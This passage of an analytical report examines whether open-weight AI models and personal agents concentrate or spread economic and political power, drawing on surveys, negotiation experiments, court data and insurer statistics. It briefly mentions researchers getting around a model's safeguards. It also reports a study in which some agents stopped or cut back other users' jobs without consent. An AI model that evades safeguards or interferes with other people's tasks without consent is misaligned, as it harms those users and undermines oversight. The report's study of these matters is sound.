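| Developer | Estimated H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
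| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's compute was equal to about 218,000 machines with eight H100 chips each. An organization that wants its own copy of K3 needs four.

These figures support Amodei's point that publishing weights does not change who controls the chips. But they do not show that chip owners keep everyone else from using them. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers. Cloud companies make money by renting chips to anyone who pays, and SpaceX even rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

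The owners' power would matter more in a chip shortage, when cloud companies could raise prices or serve their largest customers first. A tenants' union that needs a few hours of chip time a week could probably still find a host, but a start-up that needs thousands of chips might not.

### Which developers get open models into production

*The State of Open Source AI* draws on a worldwide survey that Mozilla and the research firm SlashData ran in May 2026. They asked 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications which models they used. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

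Developers using open models were less likely to run them in production (51%) than developers using closed models (63%). The gap was smaller across everyone surveyed, with about 40% running an open model in production and 45% running a closed one.

Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose with employer size, from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 staff to 73% at those with more than 1,000. For open models it stayed between 53% and 57%, whatever the employer's size.

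Developers at large firms get open models into production only slightly more often than developers at small firms do. This is evidence against the simplest version of the concentration claim, that open access mostly favors large firms. Small businesses also adopt open-source AI at higher rates than large ones, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*.

But the survey measures whether developers use a model in production, not how much work the model does, so a shop's model that sorts ten emails a day counts as much as a corporation's model that handles thousands of customers. The survey also covered only developers, so it would miss a residents' association that gave up on open models because it had nobody to install one.

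SlashData argues that immature tools must be the obstacle to using open models, because large companies would have overcome a lack of money or expertise. That is plausible, but large companies may instead have less reason to try open models. Mozilla notes that closed models come with security audits, health-privacy compliance and promises not to keep data, all of which matter to a large company's lawyers. Companies that can afford closed models may prefer to buy them for these protections.

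Developers' complaints give some support to both explanations. The most common challenge they named with open models was the cost of infrastructure or compute (27%), while only 17% said the models were not good enough. But developers who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those who still used them, and named maintenance and other operational problems more often. It seems that many users accept the cost, and that people leave because of the upkeep.

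Mozilla has an interest in these results because it campaigns for open technology and, according to Open Source For You, plans to develop its own agent harness as a source of revenue. The finding that open models mainly lack good tools could help Mozilla sell that harness. However, Mozilla also published the less flattering production figures.

### What the 4% of revenue refers to

When it launched the report, Mozilla wrote that open models handle roughly a third of real-world AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. The revenue figure comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study of requests sent through OpenRouter, where closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and received nearly 96% of the revenue.

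OpenRouter had just under 1% of the market at the time. The study leaves out chatbot subscriptions, models people run on their own machines, and models companies have customized. The 4% is therefore open models' share of spending on one service in 2025, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI as a whole.

Most of the gap between use and revenue comes from price. With 20% of tokens at $0.23 per million and 80% at $1.86, open models' share of revenue would be:

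(0.2 × 0.23) / (0.2 × 0.23 + 0.8 × 1.86) = 0.03

That is 3%, close to what Nagle and Yue found. A low share of revenue can benefit users, who keep the money a closed developer would have charged, but it also makes open developers less likely to earn enough to train the next model.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were cheaper and scored higher on public benchmarks. They acknowledge that customers may have had good reasons not to switch, including the cost of switching, trust in a brand and unwillingness to use foreign models. If the benchmarks overstate how good open models are, the true saving is smaller. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

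More recent data suggests that open developers have begun to earn more. Vercel runs a gateway that, like OpenRouter, passes software companies' requests to AI models. In June 2026, open models handled 29% of its tokens but received under 4% of the spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%, and Vercel attributes over 90% of that growth to Moonshot and Z.ai. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models had reached a record 62% of tokens by 22 August.

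The change is some evidence against Dean Ball's prediction that private companies can't keep paying for open models, because Moonshot and Z.ai published their weights and still got customers to pay more than the usual price for an open model. Vercel's customers are not typical of all businesses, though, and three months is a short time.

Intermediaries also earn money. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5% on the requests it handles, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its revenue from the size of that business. Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August.

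### Three companies with 88% of business use

*The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic has 40% of American companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Their combined share of 88% is another commonly cited figure. In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies, weighted their answers by the size of each company's AI use, and checked the results against published financial figures.

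The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for those shares is about 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 of a market split equally among four companies. Menlo's figures show the three companies' combined share rising from 69% in 2023 to 88% in 2025. OpenAI lost its lead during that time, but most of the gain went to two other closed developers. Open models' share of business use fell from 19% to 11% in the last year of that period, and Chinese open models had 1%.

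Menlo, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, ranked Anthropic first in its survey. A survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first with 56% of spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes the Andreessen Horowitz survey, which covered technology chiefs at 100 of the world's largest companies. The two firms surveyed different kinds of companies, so both results could be right, but the firms' investments make it hard to trust either result on which developer leads.

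The two surveys agree much more closely on concentration. The technology chiefs expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have a combined 89% of the market in 2026, almost the same as Menlo's 88%. Both surveys predate Kimi K3 and the growth that Vercel recorded, so the three companies' share may have fallen since.

Concentration is lower among companies that sell applications built on AI models. Menlo estimates that start-ups earned 63% of the revenue from these applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier, while established companies earned the rest. New firms can evidently compete in AI without training a frontier model, but many of them still depend on the three leading developers. The market also includes business versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so some of this revenue may belong to those developers.

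### Large American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open models. They found that companies of all sizes choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones.

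*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the investigation, which gives a rare view of how much large companies use open models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer and host interactions a day, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's.

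Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. In these cases, open weights moved money from AI developers to large companies that buy AI and to the American firms whose machines run the models. A small travel agency could use Qwen on the same terms, but it would save much less because it handles far fewer support calls.

The chairmen worry that companies will come to depend on Chinese developers. DoorDash said it could replace most models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. The chairmen also note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms could make open models better at reducing concentration, because the models would stay free for small users while the largest would have to contribute to the cost.

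*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the government to support American open models. If the ban came before that support, a small federal contractor might have to pay for a closed model or use a weaker open one, while a large contractor could absorb the cost more easily.

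### Losing access to Claude Fable 5

Running their own copy of a model protects users from decisions that a company or government makes about a hosted service. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities immediately, so it cut off everyone that day. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

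The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of models whose weights Moonshot publishes. The government could cut off access to Fable 5 within hours, but it could not have recalled copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

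Anthropic's older models kept working, so most users still had access to AI. The interruption mattered most to those who needed Fable 5's extra ability, which no open model could fully replace. A downloaded model is a dependable fallback, but it is usually weaker than the model it replaces.

People who have their own copy of a model also avoid changes that a provider makes for business reasons. A week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it through credits, then gave existing subscribers a few more days after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). An activist who runs a model at home also avoids Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

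Renting an open model gives some of the same protection, since users cut off by one government can switch to a host in another country.

### Open agent software

People can also own the harness. OpenClaw is free agent software that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The user chooses which model it works with, including closed ones. Anyone can copy and install OpenClaw without registering, so it is hard to tell from download counts or GitHub stars whether its users are mostly hobbyists, small businesses or large companies.

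Menlo found in late 2025 that 27% of start-ups' AI systems and 16% of large companies' were true agents, which plan their own steps and adapt to the results. Start-ups may therefore have adopted agents faster, but Menlo did not separate open agent software from closed, and its figures don't cover unions, charities or campaign groups.

Open agent software makes it easier to change models. Someone using Fable 5 through OpenClaw would have lost the model on 12 June but kept the software, its settings and its record of past work. They could have connected OpenClaw to a hosted copy of Kimi K2.7 that evening. Someone using an agent built into Anthropic's app would have had to use an older Claude model or start again elsewhere.

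## Experiments with people and their agents

Two people may gain unequally from the same agent, and a person with a weak agent may lose to someone with a strong one. Researchers have tested both possibilities in workplaces, in a market inside an AI company and in thousands of simulated negotiations. Because they decide who gets which model, they can separate the effect of an agent from that of its user's money or education.

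### The same assistant for everyone

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Trainers could take only small groups, so workers got the assistant on different dates, and the study compared the progress of those who had it with that of colleagues who did not yet have it.

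With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. For example, a 30% gain would take a novice from 2 problems an hour to 2.6, closer to an expert who solved 3.

Novices gained most because the assistant's makers had trained it on the company's own chats and marked those by top performers, so its suggestions passed the experts' methods on to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top workers do their jobs.

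Smaller gaps between workers do not mean workers gained power over their employer. People two months into the job who had the assistant did as well as people with more than six months' experience who did not. A company that can train newcomers this quickly has less reason to keep its experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so they could not tell how much of the benefit workers received. They also ask whether top workers should be paid for the data that trains the system.

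A 2023 trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers gave 322 of 640 small-business owners, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 a standard business guide.

The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost nearly 10%, while those above the median gained about 15%. The gain is uncertain, since a gain that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the assistant did nothing for stronger businesses. The evidence is stronger for the loss and for the difference between the two groups. If the estimates are right, an owner who earned 200 while a struggling neighbor earned 100 would end up earning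 230 to the neighbor's 90, or about 2.6 times as much.

In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. They later found that weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice, and concluded that neither the owners' questions nor the advice they received explained the result. The assistant offered several suggestions at a time, some of them bad. One owner might lose money by following generic advice to cut prices, while another might pick out a new product that customers wanted.

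This also explains why the two studies disagree. A support worker got suggestions for a narrow task from a system trained on successful answers to similar questions, so following them was usually right, while a Kenyan owner had to judge which suggestions suited the business. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also concludes from the Kenyan trial that AI and skill reinforce each other in unstructured work. Equal access may therefore help a tenant less in deciding whether to settle with a landlord than in filling in a form.

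Both assistants are much older than today's agents, and both only gave advice. The support assistant came out before ChatGPT, and the Kenyan one used a model from March 2023. An agent could also carry out the advice, which would help an owner who is short of time or technical skill but not one who picks the wrong plan. Sharp and colleagues doubt that novices would still gain the most from agents that run whole processes with little human input. A company may not need the novice if the agent does the job itself.

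### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how each volunteer received $100 to spend and said in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude models then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking with the volunteers.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey before they learned which market was real and how the markets differed.

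| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more with Opus than with Haiku |
| Price for the same item, as seller | $2.68 more with Opus |
| Price for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less with Opus |
| Fairness of each deal (1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average price was $20.05, so Opus earned sellers about 13% more and saved buyers about 12%. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

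People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They could see their results from all four markets when they chose. Outside an experiment, people don't see what a better agent would have obtained, so they have even less reason to switch.

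Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. In this market, at least, tough instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people instruct their agents does affect results.

The volunteers worked for one AI company and traded mostly cheap goods with colleagues, using money their employer had given them. Agents also chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found better trading partners as well as bargained better. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers believe the stronger one is worth its price. Because everyone had an agent, we can't tell from the experiment whether Haiku's users did better or worse than they would have without one. They might have gained from having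 an agent and still fallen behind people with Opus.

### Model size, provider and patience

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations without human participants. One model played a buyer with a budget, and another played a seller who knew the wholesale price. They bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Across six versions of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger versions got better prices in both roles.

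They also measured how much money people lose by using a weak model against a strong one. Buyers with weak models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weak models received 7% to 14% less, than in negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, so publishing weights does not remove this gap. A shopper whose phone can run only a small model would be at a disadvantage against a shop that rents enough chips to run a large one, even if both models are free to download.

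Small models also made mistakes that could be especially costly for people with little money. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and this was a greater problem when budgets were low. Agents with generous budgets, however, got smaller discounts because they tended to accept an affordable price without pushing for a better one.

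Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. In the main tests, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group agreed to contracts that would lose money for one side, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for flagships. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering.

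The risk of signing a loss-making contract therefore almost disappeared with models well below the frontier. One of the mid-level models was Qwen3-32B, an open model whose weights would take up about 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Guaranteeing everyone a basic agent, an idea Sharp and colleagues have discussed, might protect people from the worst contracts without getting them an equal share of the gains.

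Liang and Xu also looked at how buyers and sellers divided the gains. Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did better in either role. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% of the gains from a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% from a GPT-5-mini seller. Between models from different companies, strength did not reliably predict the split. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the other two flagships. Project Deal compared two Claude models, so its result might not hold between Claude and another developer's model.

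Patience mattered far more than the choice of model. In these negotiations, each side lost some profit with each extra round, and the more patient side lost less. Differences in patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. A landlord with many apartments can similarly wait longer than a tenant who has to move by Friday.

The agents reduced this advantage. When the seller was much more patient, bargaining theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but AI buyers got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, theory predicted 91%, but AI buyers got 71%. Using agents like these to negotiate could therefore help the side that is less able to wait. This may not last, because the models had fairly simple instructions and a landlord could pay for an agent trained to exploit the advantage.

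### Many agents with different owners

Citizens who each have an agent may also need those agents to work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios across four settings. It compared separate agents for each user, which could send one another messages or comments, with one shared agent that handled everyone's requests. In every scenario, the requests competed for something limited, such as appointments or money under a spending cap.

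The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. In the first two settings, the score is the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result. In the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients whom agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who lost the slot.

| Setting | Number of users | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 4 to 16 | 30% | 64% |
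| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 4 | 81% | 92% |
| Patients calling a full clinic | 17 to 52 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Friends making a group order or booking | 4 to 16 | Honored a particular user's request about half as often as the shared agent | – |

When teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. No agent seems to have taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a group's total score can rise because some members' agents interfere with other members' jobs.

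Adding a team lead helped in some settings. In the computing-budget setting, teams with any kind of lead did better than teams without one, and a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight. In the release-deadline setting, a lead combined with a clear order of priorities raised the score to 97%, but with Opus 5 the priorities alone worked about as well.

In group orders, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. The main problem seems to have been that agents checked out before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when they reran the same scenarios unchanged.

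Agents that reason alike can also crowd the same resource and get less done. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. In one test, nine jobs were left, and the servers had room for six and two. Every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent learned that the larger server was working again, and all nine chose it. They completed six jobs when they could have completed eight.

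Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread requests out better in two of the models tested. Residents who all use the same model could have a similar problem if their agents all research the same flaw in a building plan and none of the others.

These results suggest that giving everyone an agent is not enough for citizens to act together, which fits the theory of collective action. But the users in *Worse Together* competed for a scarce resource, whereas residents negotiating with a factory at least share an opponent. The idle agents also were not free riding in Olson's sense, because their own users' jobs went undone. Nobody outside the group was trying to defeat it.

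The shared agent's success does not mean citizens should give up their own agents. The shared agent could see every request and decide for everyone, so in real life whoever controlled it would choose whose request to drop. A residents' association would first have to agree on who should control it.

Many of the fixes were simple rules that a group could write in advance. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the score for separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the shared agent's. But coordination uses a lot of computing. Running 74 of the scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At $1 per million tokens, a group would pay $46 each time it had to settle something.

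### Can small open models persuade as well as large closed ones?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people no model had tried to persuade.

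Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough for a laptop, initially moved opinions by about 6 points. With a technique designed to make it more persuasive, it moved them by about 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training compute adds 1.59 points. To gain 3 points from scale alone, a developer would therefore have to multiply its compute by:

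10^(3 / 1.59) ≈ 77

So a small open model can match a much larger closed one, but in this case it needed help from a closed model. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. Few campaign groups could afford to collect so much data. But if someone published an open model that did the same job, every group could use it.

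Such a release might narrow the gap, because the technique added 2.3 points to open models on average and only 0.6 to closed ones, but it would not necessarily eliminate the gap. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5, which suggests that a developer's training methods can matter more than size. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found differences between four newer closed models in a test with 6,157 people, with Grok 4 the least persuasive. The test included no open models, so it's unclear how well the best of them would compare today.

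Other results suggest that holding a lot of data on voters gives an organization only a small advantage. Giving a model personal information about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, and anyone can write that instruction. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a group that insists on the truth may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

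Participants in the experiment were also paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A campaign group with an equally persuasive model would first have to find people willing to talk to the model, while the owner of a popular chatbot already has millions of users.

### Real stakes, longer periods and opponents who adapt

The support workers and the Kenyan owners had their livelihoods at stake, but the people in Project Deal risked only a few dollars, and nobody could lose anything in the simulated negotiations. Someone selling a house would probably read the contract before signing it, or pay a lawyer to read it. Such checks could prevent an agent's worst mistakes, but they might also widen the gap between people who can afford good advice and people who can't.

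Most of the experiments were also short. Otis and colleagues surveyed the Kenyan businesses for about two months after introducing the assistant, which is too short to tell whether struggling owners learned to choose better advice or went out of business. A month after the first persuasion experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Nobody tested whether the effect would last through a long campaign in which the other side also used AI.

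*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 argued for the views of academic economists, found that a model becomes less persuasive when people believe it is biased. A political party could therefore respond to a rival's chatbot by convincing voters that it is biased, without needing a better model of its own.

In negotiations, the loser could switch to another model, and the winner could study the weaknesses of whichever model most people use. Open weights would make studying a model easier, because a company could download a tenants' union's model and practice against it thousands of times before negotiating. The union could do the same if the company used an open model, but could afford fewer rounds.

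None of these experiments compared open access with restricted access. Researchers could get closer to that comparison by recruiting tenants and landlords with real disputes, giving some pairs the same open model and others no agent, and varying how much computing each side can buy. They could then record who won each dispute and what rent the tenants were paying a year later.

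## Agents in use: courts, campaigns, cyberattacks and states

People now use AI to sue employers, challenge insurers and write to regulators, and the institutions they face use it too. Records of these disputes show how AI performs when money is at stake and opponents fight back. But most of the disputes involve chatbots that draft text, and it is rarely clear whether the model was open or closed. The records are therefore better evidence about wide access to AI than about access that no provider controls.

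### People who sue without a lawyer

For about two decades, people representing themselves accounted for roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They were involved in 41,490 new cases that year, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Nearly all the growth came from people suing without a lawyer, while the number of defendants without one fell slightly.

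The growth was concentrated in cases where drafting is much of the work, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosure disputes, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases, which suggests that AI played a part. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares these cases with petitions from prisoners, who have little access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group, though, because nearly all of them already represented themselves.

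Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts is not convinced that AI caused the rise. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he points out that debts and defaults have also grown, and that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. But the recent rise is about 79%, so economic trouble is unlikely to explain most of it.

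Software that detects AI-written text can't settle the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings known to contain AI errors, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California.

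Most of these plaintiffs still lose. Shah and Levy found that clear wins remained below 1% in self-represented cases that ended within six months. Judges dismissed 63% of these cases, compared with 60% before AI. But because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. This is the best evidence that plaintiffs gained something, since people who settle usually get some money or a concession, though Shah and Levy had no data on the terms.

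Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without signs of AI, even though the AI-style complaints cited more law. Plaintiffs won three of the 47 AI-style cases that ended in a clear judgment, too few cases to tell whether AI affects the chance of winning. The higher dismissal rate may reflect weaker claims rather than harm from AI. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of drafting and discouraging advice from lawyers used to keep weak claims out of court, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users.

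The new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest people either. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the court fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, sued four universities for rejecting his son. About 80 lawyers and legal organizations had not taken his case. He used AI and partly defeated one university's attempt to have his suit dismissed. A defense lawyer told Law360 about another plaintiff, who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI's help, and had her case thrown out. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. The contrast fits Toyama's argument that technology amplifies the abilities people already have.

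By April 2026, a researcher in Paris had counted more than 1,200 instances worldwide of courts penalizing people for AI-generated errors, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Many of those penalized were lawyers, one of whom had to pay $109,700. A large firm can afford such a penalty far more easily than someone suing over lost wages.

### How opponents and courts respond

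Even a weak lawsuit can pressure the other side, which has to pay someone to answer it. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) describes mortgage companies facing a surge of suits from people representing themselves, with invented citations and discredited arguments. Shah and Levy worry more about federal agencies, which cannot easily hire enough lawyers to keep up. Individuals could gain leverage over a government this way, but the backlog would also delay people with strong claims.

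Judges also face the extra work. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were adding 158% more entries to each court's records in their first six months than before AI. Entries per self-represented case had risen by 38%, compared with 23% in cases where lawyers represented both sides. Current guidance bars judges from responding by using AI to draft opinions. So far, cases take about as long as they used to.

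Cheap legal drafting has not hurt the most expensive lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American law firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025, although their lawyers billed barely more hours. This may be because clients moved routine work to cheaper firms and kept the largest firms for cases where price mattered least, which let those firms charge more. A corporation facing a self-represented plaintiff can still buy the best legal judgment.

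### Debt collectors

State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, and in many of these a company is suing a person over a debt. Fewer than 4% of the people sued have a lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). In four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all debt cases in 2025, nearly five times as many cases as it filed in 2019.

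Better software is part of the reason. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), says technology has made it profitable to sue over smaller debts. People who owed little used to be safe because suing them cost too much. The National Center for State Courts has suggested that AI filing systems may be adding to the increase, but nobody has shown by how much. Ordinary software and record household debt could explain a lot of it.

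Debt buyers can also spread the cost of a new system over many cases. If AI saves $20 per filing, someone who sues once saves $20, while a company that files 100,000 cases saves $2 million, which makes it worthwhile to pay engineers to build and maintain the system.

Courts can use AI to protect the people being sued. Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford on a tool that helps staff check whether a debt buyer's documents support its claim. In early tests, staff using AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than staff without it, Pew reports. A defendant would benefit without having an agent or knowing that the court used one. Courts need the help, since research in three states that require such documents suggests judges may be approving claims without checking them thoroughly.

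### Patients and insurers

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. Most patients accept a refusal, although those who appeal often succeed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures for the largest insurers.

| Type of insurance | Standard requests refused | Refusals overturned on appeal |
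|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, private plans mostly for older people | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves | 18% | 43% |

An agent could help more with appealing a refusal of health coverage than with a lawsuit, because an appeal often depends on supplying the right medical evidence and meeting a published standard. It could also tell people that they may appeal. In a survey covered by AJMC (2026), about half of people refused coverage did not appeal. Among those who did not appeal a refusal of advance approval, 34% were unsure whether they had the right to, and 32% did not know whom to contact.

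The possible gains are large. IntuitionLabs, citing KFF, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they appealed. The number of successful appeals was therefore about:

4,100,000 × 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000

If AI doubled the number of appeals and the extra ones succeeded only half as often, patients would win another 190,000.

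Several services already offer this kind of help. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, the nonprofit Counterforce Health is free, while Claimable charges $50 per case and says about three in four users get their refusal reversed. That rate is only a little above the 67% for Medicare Advantage appeals in general, and Claimable chooses which conditions it covers, so its main benefit may be getting people to appeal at all.

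Insurers can work faster too. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. By 2025, insurers were answering a typical request for advance approval in about a day, a speed KFF attributes partly to AI and electronic systems.

It is hard to tell whether AI has led insurers to refuse more care. For several years, Medicare Advantage insurers have reported how many requests they receive and refuse, but federal rules require only percentages for the other two kinds of insurance. None of the required figures separate decisions made with AI from the rest. In New York, the share of appealed refusals that were overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports, but the study behind those figures did not link the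 rise to AI. Patients who use AI to appeal probably gain, but patients as a group could still lose if insurers refuse many more requests and most people still don't appeal.

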